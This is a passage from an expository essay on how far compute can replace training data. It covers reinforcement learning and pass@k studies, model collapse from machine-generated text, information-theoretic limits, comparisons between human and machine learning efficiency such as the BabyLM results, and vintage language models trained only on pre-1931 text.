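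When the reward instead measured how many single-character edits separated each attempt from the target quotation, RL could teach behaviour that the original model almost never produced. But the program needs the quotation to calculate that distance, so every score gives the model a little information about it, and the compute helps the model find text that the developer already had.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

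In 2025, researchers began to argue over whether RL gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the sceptical case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RL did better on a single attempt, but the base models they started from caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.

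An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. It averages 5 per cent on one attempt, but with 128 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. If RL raises the chance to 95 per cent on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, the average on one attempt rises to 57 per cent, but the model can solve only six problems, however many attempts it gets.

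Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes in mathematics after many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest ones. In most cases, at least one attempt used sound reasoning. The pattern also held for programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by luck. Unlike RL, training on a stronger model's answers raised the score at every number of attempts, as one would expect if those answers gave the model information it lacked.

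Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found evidence that RL can teach a model new abilities. They first taught a model to apply individual functions to strings of text, then used RL on problems that combined two functions. The model learned combinations it had never seen and solved problems with more than two functions. It could also combine functions in a different task, provided it already knew that task's individual functions. Next-token training on the same data achieved neither result. Yuan and colleagues argue that the sceptics' finding holds only for tasks the base model can already do fairly well.

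Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with small models whose training data they controlled completely. Pretraining covered arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. On problems of that length, RL improved accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128. When they applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with up to 20. They also changed the setting of the problems, for example from a zoo to a school. After RL, the skill transferred to the new setting if that setting had made up at least 1 per cent of the pretraining data, but not if it had made up only 0.1 per cent.

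Other experiments produced conflicting results on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained on number puzzles could solve larger puzzles and use forms of solution they had not seen before. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and scored close to zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer ones only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part problems.

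*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a simple explanation for the conflict. Qu taught small models to rotate a five-digit string and to add three to its first digit, then used RL on problems that needed both. The models could do each operation almost perfectly on its own. The table gives their single-attempt success rates (%) on the combined problems.

| Model | Combined examples seen before RL | Before RL | After RL |
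|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0 | 98.9 |

Qu found that before RL, Gemma could already solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were enough for RL to improve the model, even though it appears to have learned from nothing. A difference between two base models that is too small to show up on a test of 150 problems can therefore determine whether RL succeeds or fails completely.

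*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, trained by RL without worked solutions. The share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose at first and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single attempt kept climbing. The paper concludes that RL first uncovers methods that pretraining left unused and then makes them reliable, but can't supply mathematical concepts missing from the pretraining data.

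Further training may add few new abilities even to agents that use tools, which might seem to have more to gain because web text contains few records of such work. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), RL raised the number of questions that a search agent could ever answer from 77 to 81 in 100, a difference small enough to be chance. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three sets of agent tasks. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the post-trained model gained less from extra attempts, up to 128 per task. On a simulated shopping site, post-training raised the share of tasks that Google's largest Gemma 4 model always solved from zero to 26 per cent, but also raised the share it never solved from 12 to 44 per cent.

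Oh and colleagues gave the base models extra help formatting tool calls and turned off the finished models' thinking mode, so the comparison may understate what later training added. The companies had also used kinds of training other than RL.

The distinction between new abilities and more reliable ones matters less for long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half of the time will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the task 36 per cent of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but completing the whole task is in practice a new ability. RL can also build on its own results, because a model that learns to solve one kind of problem reliably can start to solve slightly harder ones. Compute can therefore extend a model's abilities well beyond what it learned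 from its original data, as long as each stage gives it some successes to learn from.

### Mathematics and open-ended work

As in chess, proving a theorem in formal mathematics requires no new observations, because the theorem follows from axioms, and a proof checker can decide whether each step is valid. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

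This is the most impressive case so far of compute producing knowledge that nobody had written down. But whereas AlphaZero started from only the rules of chess, these agents had been trained on a great deal of human mathematics, which narrowed their search. They may also have had a more specific clue. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

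Results are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In a November 2026 trial, Epoch AI staff graded the results by hand, and six models fell short of the organisation's standard for employees. According to Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

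We would expect this pattern if compute can replace data only where answers are easy to check. If an expert needs an hour to judge a research report, judging a thousand attempts at each of a thousand reports would take a million hours, so expert time would become the limit instead of data. Models can grade one another's reports, but Epoch AI also found that they rated their own output above better human work, so training on their grades could reinforce the same mistakes. A grader with better judgement would remove much of this obstacle, so the gap may close without any change in how models learn.

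### Agents learning from real environments

An agent that can act can also make up for missing data by collecting some itself. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how well this works on 134 tasks in areas such as scientific modelling, software, optimisation and games. Human experts took an average of 57 hours on each task. Agents worked for at least 12 hours, ran their own tests, and could submit their work to a hidden judge that returned scores or comments. Their parameters stayed fixed, so they could learn only by keeping notes, code and earlier results.

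Progress on single tasks was erratic, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. But after about 38,000 hours of work in total, the average over all tasks closely followed a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S is the best score so far and t is the time spent. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steeply the score climbs. For an imaginary agent with a ceiling of 60 points, a halfway time of one hour and β equal to 1, the score would be 30 after one hour, 48 after four and 55 after twelve. Another twelve hours would add only about 2 points.

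The ceiling is the score that a particular model would approach with unlimited time and the same tools and feedback. If it is below 100, the model won't reach a perfect score through more time alone. It would need better feedback, better use of its experience or more initial ability. But one model's ceiling is a poor guide to the next model's. ByteDance found that the speed at which leading models learn from these environments has doubled roughly every three months.

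The exact height of each ceiling is uncertain. Three other S-shaped curves fitted the averages almost as well, and curves that agree over 12 hours can level off at different heights. The very close fit is also partly to be expected, because an average of best-so-far scores can never fall and becomes smoother as researchers add tasks. The evidence that progress slows is stronger. A curve that rose steadily with the logarithm of time had nearly twice the error, though it also had one fewer constant to adjust. For two of the models, the S-shape still held over 72 hours on 18 of the tasks.

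Agents that kept working from their earlier results did better than agents that started over several times. The extra hours helped partly because the agents kept getting new information from their environment, which an agent that could only think would not have had.

### Training on machine-generated text

Developers also use compute to have models write training text, and the results depend on what other information goes into that text. Tang and colleagues had their RL-trained model solve each problem several times, and a checker added information by rejecting wrong answers. They kept the shortest correct solution and had the model cut redundant steps. They then retrained the original base model on these solutions, and it scored 88.1 per cent on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 84.2 for the model that wrote them.

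A stronger model can add information too. When Tang and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, by RL alone, it scored 65.3 per cent on the same competition. It scored 78.0 per cent when trained on the larger model's solutions. Rewriting web pages can help for a different reason. The facts come from the original pages, but clearer wording makes them easier to learn.

A model trained on unselected text from a similar model can lose rare subjects. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease. Even a model that reproduces this frequency exactly has a 37 per cent chance of writing 1,000 documents without mentioning the disease. A model trained only on those documents can't learn that the disease exists, and neither can any model trained only on its output. Common subjects make up a slightly larger share of the text with each generation.

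In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the output had degraded so much that the model responded to a prompt about medieval church building with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round slowed the decline considerably.

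This experiment is harsher than normal practice, because developers don't throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the existing collection instead of replacing it, and the models stopped getting steadily worse. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its starting value if the data accumulates. Machine-generated text therefore need not ruin a model, but without a checker, a better teacher model or an outside source, it adds no new information about the world.

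### The theoretical limit

Information theory states this limit exactly. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data a learner has, and Z anything the learner computes from Y alone. Write I(X;Y) for the number of bits that Y reveals about X. Then:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The output of a computation on a dataset can't contain more information about the world than the dataset itself, however long the computation runs. This result is called the data processing inequality.

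However, the inequality assumes that whoever reads the data can draw every possible conclusion from them. For example, the product of two very large prime numbers completely determines both primes, so in information theory it contains all the information needed to identify them. In practice, a person who has the product but not enormous computing power can't find the primes, and learns something new when told what they are.

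In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that accounts for this difference. They describe a dataset in two parts, a model of its patterns and the details that the model fails to predict. Among models that run within a fixed amount of compute, the best one makes the whole description shortest. They call the length of that model the data's *epiplexity*, which measures how much structure a learner with limited compute can extract.

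A rough way to measure how much a network can learn from a dataset is to train the network on it and add up how far the loss is above its final value at each point in training. Random digits give a total of almost zero, because the loss never falls. A single sentence repeated a million times also gives a very small total, because the loss falls at once. Text with many layers of pattern gives a large total, because the loss keeps falling as the network learns more of them.

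By standard measures of information, AlphaZero's trained network contains almost no information beyond the program that produced it, because the game's rules and the training program are short and anyone who reran them with the same random numbers would get the same network. But a chess player with limited time could learn a great deal from the network. Computation can therefore raise epiplexity, the information that an observer with limited computation can learn, without adding any outside facts.

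In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited compute could calculate every future state from the rules alone, but one who can't do that has to learn about the recurring shapes that move and collide on the grid, which aren't described in the rules. In this sense, a learner can end up with more structure than the process that generated its data.

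Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, but not whether that structure is useful. A network could learn a lot from a complex board game and still know nothing about medicine. Epiplexity also doesn't give a general rate at which compute can replace data. In the language experiments with repeated text and ensembles, extra computation had the same effect as at most about 13 times as much data, while in chess it replaced all of the human games. Compute can replace more data when more of the answers already follow from what the learner has.

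### "That Alien Message"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that most people greatly underestimate how much can be inferred from a little data. His story "That Alien Message" describes a world of exceptionally clever people who notice a pattern in the brightness of the stars. The pattern turns out to be a series of pictures from outside their universe, arriving so slowly that they have years to study each one. They work out the physics of the outer world, realise they live in a simulation, and eventually outwit the beings who run it. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

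If a theory takes 200 bits to write down, 200 well-chosen bits of evidence are enough to single it out, and one webcam picture contains millions of bits. But most of those bits are about irrelevant things, such as the colour of the wall. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by only about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A machine given only webcam pictures could think of general relativity and perhaps favour it for its elegance, but it would need other observations to confirm it.

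The search is a bigger obstacle. There are 2^200, or about 10^60, possible theories of 200 bits. Testing each with a single operation would take over 10^33 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Scientists can skip bad theories without testing them, partly because they know from experience which kinds have worked before, but that experience is also data.

Cannell replies that inference of this kind would need the compute of a whole civilisation. He estimates that a human upbringing takes 10^25 operations, so eight billion upbringings would take about 8 × 10^34, which is 160 million times Grok 4's total. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, he expects a cluster of 1,000 high-end chips to run between 100 and 1,000 human-level agents at once. Even 1,000 agents, each with a full human upbringing, would use only 10^28 operations, one eight-millionth of the civilisation's total.

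This reply is strong only for agents of the size Cannell has in mind. Most members of a civilisation don't do physics, so the story may require thousands of times less thinking than the civilisation's total. And if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a single run would reach the figure for eight billion people about twelve years after Grok 4, though limits on chip production and electricity supply make such growth unlikely.

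Before the first picture arrives, the people in the story also have the advantage of their own universe to observe, with its own physics, mathematics and centuries of recorded experiments. The message adds little data, but they interpret it using everything else they know. The story is therefore good evidence that a learner with a rich background can learn a great deal from a few new observations, but much weaker evidence about a learner that has had almost nothing to observe.

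## Why people learn from so much less data

People learn language, and much of what they know, from far fewer words than any leading language model is trained on. Psychologists estimate how many words children hear by extrapolating from recorded samples. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the upper end at about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million. People raised in homes with little conversation may hear only around 30 million words by age 20, and they still learn to talk and can pick up the rules of a new board game.

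Dwarkesh Patel gets the same 200 million words by multiplying 2,000 words an hour by the roughly 100,000 hours a person spends awake before adulthood. He estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 130,000 times as much text as those 200 million words, if an English word averages 1.3 tokens.

Counting everything the senses take in gives a very different answer. The eyes send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, close to the figure Koch and colleagues published in 2006 from recordings of guinea-pig retinas. Cannell multiplies this by 10^9 seconds to get 10^16 bits by age 30. At his conversion of 10 bits per token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text comes to 3.3 × 10^14 bits, so the person has taken in 30 times as much data as the model. But much of what people see is the same few rooms and faces.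 Patel puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, or at most about 10^13 bits at 10 bits per token. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand, largely because nobody knows how much sensory input is worth counting.

### What the genome can hold

Children may need less data partly because evolution has given them some knowledge from birth. Some psychologists credit infants with inborn "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, and Frank lists this as one possible explanation for the gap.

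The size of the genome limits how much this can explain. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is based on a whole byte per pair.) The brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses. Even if the entire genome were used only to set their strengths, it would have one bit for every 33,000 synapses.

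Patel concludes that evolution found good settings and loss functions for the brain, and that each person learns the equivalent of a model's parameters from scratch. This is plausible because a learning procedure takes far less space to describe than the knowledge it produces. For example, the code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the finished model.

A little inherited information can still save a lot of data. With the ten lamps, knowing that only one lamp matters cut the number of patterns needed from 1,024 to five. The genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained language model, but it has plenty of room for a good learning rule and some useful biases. Those biases must be fairly general, since people also learn reading, chess and programming quickly, and evolution has not had time to prepare the brain specifically for any of them.

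### Blind and deaf people

People born blind are generally as intelligent as anyone else, which suggests that rich sensory input doesn't explain the gap. Steven Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain. On Cannell's figures, someone born blind would then take in less than 10^14 bits by age 30, under a third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text.

Blind people learn a good deal about sight from language. In 2019, Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to compare the meanings of verbs such as "peek", "stare" and "sparkle", and the two groups gave very similar answers.

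Deaf people's development shows that access to language matters more than whether it is heard or seen. Deaf children with signing parents reach language milestones at about the usual ages. Many others have hearing parents who don't sign, and get little usable language in their early years. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi found in 2002 that deaf adults from this second group had lasting trouble with the grammar of a language they learned later, while deaf adults who had known any language early, signed or spoken, did well.

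This is strong evidence that no single sense is essential and that the number of bits matters little. It can't show that a learner could do without the senses altogether, because a blind child still touches, hears and moves around in the world that people talk about. A model trained only on text has to learn what objects such as cups are from sentences about them.

### Brain size and compute per word

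Larger networks need less data, and the brain probably has more connections than any language model has parameters. But under Chinchilla's formula, even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 7 to 8.5. In the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that leaves a factor of at least 15,000 unexplained. Patel takes this as a sign that people are on a different scaling curve.

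The brain also seems to do much more computing for each word it hears. Estimates of the compute in a human upbringing centre on 10^24 to 10^25 operations. Dividing by 200 million words gives:

10^24 / (2 × 10^8) = 5 × 10^15 operations per word

10^25 / (2 × 10^8) = 5 × 10^16 operations per word

A language model with a trillion active parameters uses 6 × 10^12 operations per token in training, so the brain does about 800 to 8,000 times as much. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates only 49 billion parameters and uses about 3 × 10^11 operations per token. Its total training compute is about the same as the higher estimate for a person, but it was trained on 130,000 times as much language.

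These ratios are very rough. The estimates of the brain's speed that Carlsmith considered span a factor of 10,000. Most of the brain's work also doesn't involve words, such as seeing, walking and keeping the body upright. Cannell assigns about a tenth of the brain to language and estimates that this part performs 10^24 operations by age 30. He puts the total number of words at 3 billion, counting a person's inner monologue as well as speech and text. His figures give only 3 × 10^14 operations per word, about 55 times as many as the trillion-parameter model uses.

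Even so, the brain does more computation per word in every version of the calculation. People may therefore need less data partly because they use extra computation to learn more from each experience. The brain can go over the day's events again while a person rests or sleeps, and recordings from rats show that their brains replay patterns of activity from earlier experiences.

Machines can make the same trade in simple environments. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues described in 2024, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan ahead and learn more from past experience. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human reference score on 15. It failed badly on games that need long exploration, scoring about 100 on one where the human score was around 70,000.

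In language, however, extra compute has so far replaced much less data. The savings have been at most about 16-fold from repeated passes and 13-fold from q0's ensembles. If the brain saves thousands of times as much data by computing more, it must use that computation in a way that today's training methods don't.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests how much a network can learn from the number of words a child hears. The main "Strict" track allows 100 million words, and "Strict-Small" allows 10 million. The official training text includes children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the third edition, which drew 32 models.

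The models were best at grammar. On BLiMP, a test that asks which of two similar sentences is grammatical, some models limited to 100 million words of training text did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The models did much worse on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, where they scored only a few points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Humans and the Llama model also scored higher than they did on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

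Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the models with plain prompts instead of training them further for each task. They concluded that networks trained on so little data don't reliably develop in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from the prompt. They cite earlier work that found that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 10 to 20 times what a person hears by adulthood. Children can learn a new game from a short explanation long before they have heard 100 million words.

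Changes to training objectives and architectures generally did best. GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. It averaged up to 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 55.4 for an ordinary GPT-2 of similar size trained on the same text. Putting the training text in a child-like order, from easy to hard, was popular but less effective.

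The models had as many words as a child but far less compute. The GPT-BERT baseline took about 10^18 FLOP, while a ten-year-old's brain has performed at least 3 × 10^23 operations by the earlier estimates. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and scores in the text-only tracks, but this is weak evidence that compute doesn't matter. They had limited entrants to about ten passes through the text, partly because extra passes had improved results the year before. But as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out, the rules don't limit FLOP directly, so entrants could still use larger networks or more computation per pass.

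The q0 experiment went much further, using roughly 10^21 FLOP to train on 100 million tokens. This was equivalent to having about 1.3 billion tokens, still fewer than the 2.5 billion at which in-context learning begins to appear.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth challenge, which keeps the two limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on that track in May 2026 was 80.75 per cent. Grammar is a narrow measure, though. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that even the best early BabyLM entries couldn't produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by age two.

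### Choosing what to learn

People also control much of their own learning. A student can skip what she knows, ask about what confuses her and have a teacher correct her mistakes, while a model in pretraining processes whatever text it is given.

In principle, a learner who chooses which questions to ask can need far less data. Suppose someone has picked a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and will tell you whether it is above any number you name. If you halve the range each time, ten questions are enough. If someone else names the numbers at random and you only listen, you will usually need to hear more than a thousand answers to be certain.

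Gert Westermann, a psychologist quoted in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, thinks children learn language so easily because they take an active role in a rich social and physical world. But children can learn to speak with little individual attention. Casillas, Brown and Levinson reported in 2020 that young children in a Mayan village were spoken to directly for under four minutes an hour, yet reached early speech milestones at about the usual ages.

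The third BabyLM Challenge tested interaction directly by letting small models learn from a larger one. In the winning entry, a student model wrote story endings, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Training then pushed the student towards endings that scored well. The student's overall score was 37.6, below the 43.5 of the best GPT-BERT baseline, which learned from ordinary text. Better teaching could still help a great deal, because the rules required the larger models to be fairly weak and researchers have had little time to refine such methods.

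Comparisons may also overlook the language children produce themselves, which *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* treats as part of their input. Even if counting it doubled the number of words, it would explain only a factor of two in the data gap.

Active learning looks more important for older learners. A student stuck on one step of a proof can ask about it, whereas a model in reinforcement learning may need hundreds of attempts to find out which step was wrong. Patel points out that educated people don't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each new skill.

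### Recordings from a child's head

Head-mounted cameras let researchers train networks on what children see and hear. Vong and colleagues trained one in 2024 on 61 hours of video from one child. According to *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025), the training set had about 600,000 frames and 37,500 sentences spoken to the child. The network learned which frames went with which sentences and could then often pick the picture that matched a word. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to three children, with seven times as much transcribed speech.

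Unlike children, these networks sometimes have trouble applying what they have learned to new places. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that a model trained on video from three babies in four homes did very poorly on video that 923 adults had filmed at 74 sites. Unfamiliar background objects and the adults' higher viewpoint caused some of the drop.

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from changing the training objective. The network is given one frame of video and a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The visible tenth is too small to show what everything looks like, so the network must take appearances from the first frame and use the visible patches to work out how things moved.

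After training, a short program can get answers from the network without labelled examples. For instance, to find the edges of a cup, the program shifts one patch of the cup and checks which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. A network trained on 868 hours of video from 34 children was over 90 per cent accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It rivalled several systems trained on human labels at tracking motion and separating objects. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

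When Aw and colleagues hid equal parts of both frames instead, the same kind of network trained on the same video did substantially worse. This result is some of the clearest evidence that part of the gap comes from the objective, which is part of the architectural prior. They also argue that the programs querying the network are short enough for a genome to encode, while the network itself learns from experience.

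But the method has learned no words or categories, and it predicts less than half a second ahead. Language has been harder. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of camera recordings from 20 English-speaking families. On a grammar test where guessing gives 50 per cent, a small GPT-2 scored 55 per cent when trained on one family's data, an average of 142,000 tokens, and 67 per cent when trained on all 2.8 million tokens. On world knowledge it stayed at 50 per cent.

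This is a small test, since a talkative household produces 2.8 million tokens in about two or three months. But Feng and colleagues found that most of their models improved faster on dialogues written by GPT-4 than on real family talk. They also cite earlier evidence that speech to children may be less useful for training than BabyLM's mixture. Children's input doesn't seem to be unusually good data for today's networks.

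### Whether the comparison is fair

In 2026, a writer on LessWrong argued that much of the gap comes from comparing people who already know a great deal with models that start from scratch. A teenager may learn to drive in 20 or 30 hours, but only after some 16 years of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. It is fairer to compare those lessons with teaching a new task to a trained model, which can also learn quickly. A leading language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, and GPT-6 Astra solved most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median person.

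A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues shows how much people rely on what they already know. They redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, enemies and other objects. People finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the disguised version.

The LessWrong writer adds that AI companies have had little reason to train on less data, because new web text has been cheaper than getting more out of old text. The comparison with people also overstates the gap, because a frontier model learns dozens of languages and more medicine, law and programming than any one person could. Some of its trillions of tokens therefore go toward knowledge that no one person has.

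Byrnes replied that the gap remains even when people and AI systems have the same experience. Nobody knows of a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then learn to drive as well as a person from 30 hours of practice. He says companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because it would have been far easier than the approach they took. He also objects to treating mental rehearsal as a source of extra data, because a person replaying a memory isn't paying much attention to the world.

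The writer conceded that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is far more driving than a teenager does in lessons, but much less experience than a teenager has gained over a lifetime. Nobody has tried this, and companies can't fit a network of that size into a car's computer, so the lack of such a system is weaker evidence than Byrnes suggests.

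The two sides also disagree about how much compute it would take to close the gap. The LessWrong writer expects most of the remedies to use more compute, whereas Byrnes expects that a better algorithm will let people train human-level AI on a single gaming chip.

Prior knowledge explains how quickly adults learn new tasks much better than it explains how little data people need in total. A newborn has no education to draw on, and the genome is too small to provide one. BabyLM also removes the difference in breadth, and its models still can't do what children do with the same number of words, though the models lack a child's senses and compute.

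### Which factor the gap belongs to

The most plausible main reason people need less data is their architectural prior, specifically their learning rule and objective. Better data is the least convincing explanation, because blind and deaf people do well with much less sensory input, and today's networks get no special benefit from training on the words children hear. Choosing what to study probably helps older learners, but a small child has limited control over what other people say.

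Compute is harder to separate from the prior. People probably use much more compute per word than networks do, but giving a network more compute for the same text soon stops helping much. The brain's advantage would then be a learning rule that can turn extra computation into knowledge. Aw and colleagues showed that a better training objective can make a large difference in vision, but no comparable result exists for language.

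A more direct test would be to train networks on 200 million words and a childhood's worth of video, using 10^24 FLOP, the lower estimate for a human upbringing. At the price per FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, the compute would cost about $1 million. If today's methods produced a system nearly as capable as an adult, compute would explain most of why people need less data. The experiments with repeated text and ensembles suggest that today's methods would fall far short.

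## What models can do when knowledge is kept out of their training

Researchers can test how training text affects a neural network by keeping the architecture and compute fixed and changing only the text, as Li and colleagues did when they compared web datasets. They can't do this with people, since nobody can raise the same child twice, once with a library and once without. Comparisons between people and machines, or between two companies' models, never isolate one factor this well.

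Some researchers train "vintage" language models only on text written before a chosen date. Others start with modern text and delete a single subject, such as medicine, before training.

### A language model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presented the largest vintage model yet trained. The model learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. It had 13 billion parameters, which matches Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The team also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using the same architecture and compute.

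The two models did about equally well on tests of core language understanding and tests with numbers. A network can evidently learn to follow written English about as well from old newspapers and law reports as from web pages. On tests of knowledge, talkie did worse, as expected of a model trained on nothing about the past century. Removing questions that would have made no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

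Levine and colleagues suspect that the other half comes from bad scans and a different mix of subjects. Nobody published digital text in 1930, so software had to read every page from an image, and it made many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff". In controlled experiments, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, averaged over 63 tests. Simple cleanup rules raised this to about 70 per cent. If this efficiency works like a compute multiplier, talkie learned as much from its 2 × 10^22 FLOP as it would have learned from 1.4 × 10^22 with perfect transcriptions. The mix of subjects may matter more, since that loss is fairly small.

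The wording of modern tests also puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They kept only the questions from HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations, that covered timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. They had Claude rewrite some of these in the style of the period, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 25.

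| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Modern wording | Period wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 66.2 | 54.0 |

TypewriterLM trails GPT-2 XL by 12 points on the modern wording but by only about 1 on the period wording. Dropping the modern topics had made almost no difference to either model. The two columns aren't perfectly matched, because Claude rewrote only 2,048 of the 5,362 questions, but the effect is too large for that to explain. Much of what looks like weaker common sense in a model trained on old text is unfamiliarity with the way people write now.

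### Learning to program from examples

Because talkie's training text predates digital computers, Levine and colleagues could test whether it would learn to program from examples alone. They showed vintage models of several sizes a few Python functions, then gave each model 100 attempts at every problem in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming tasks. The modern twins, whose training data included plenty of code from the web, did far better. The number of problems the vintage models solved rose only slowly with model size.

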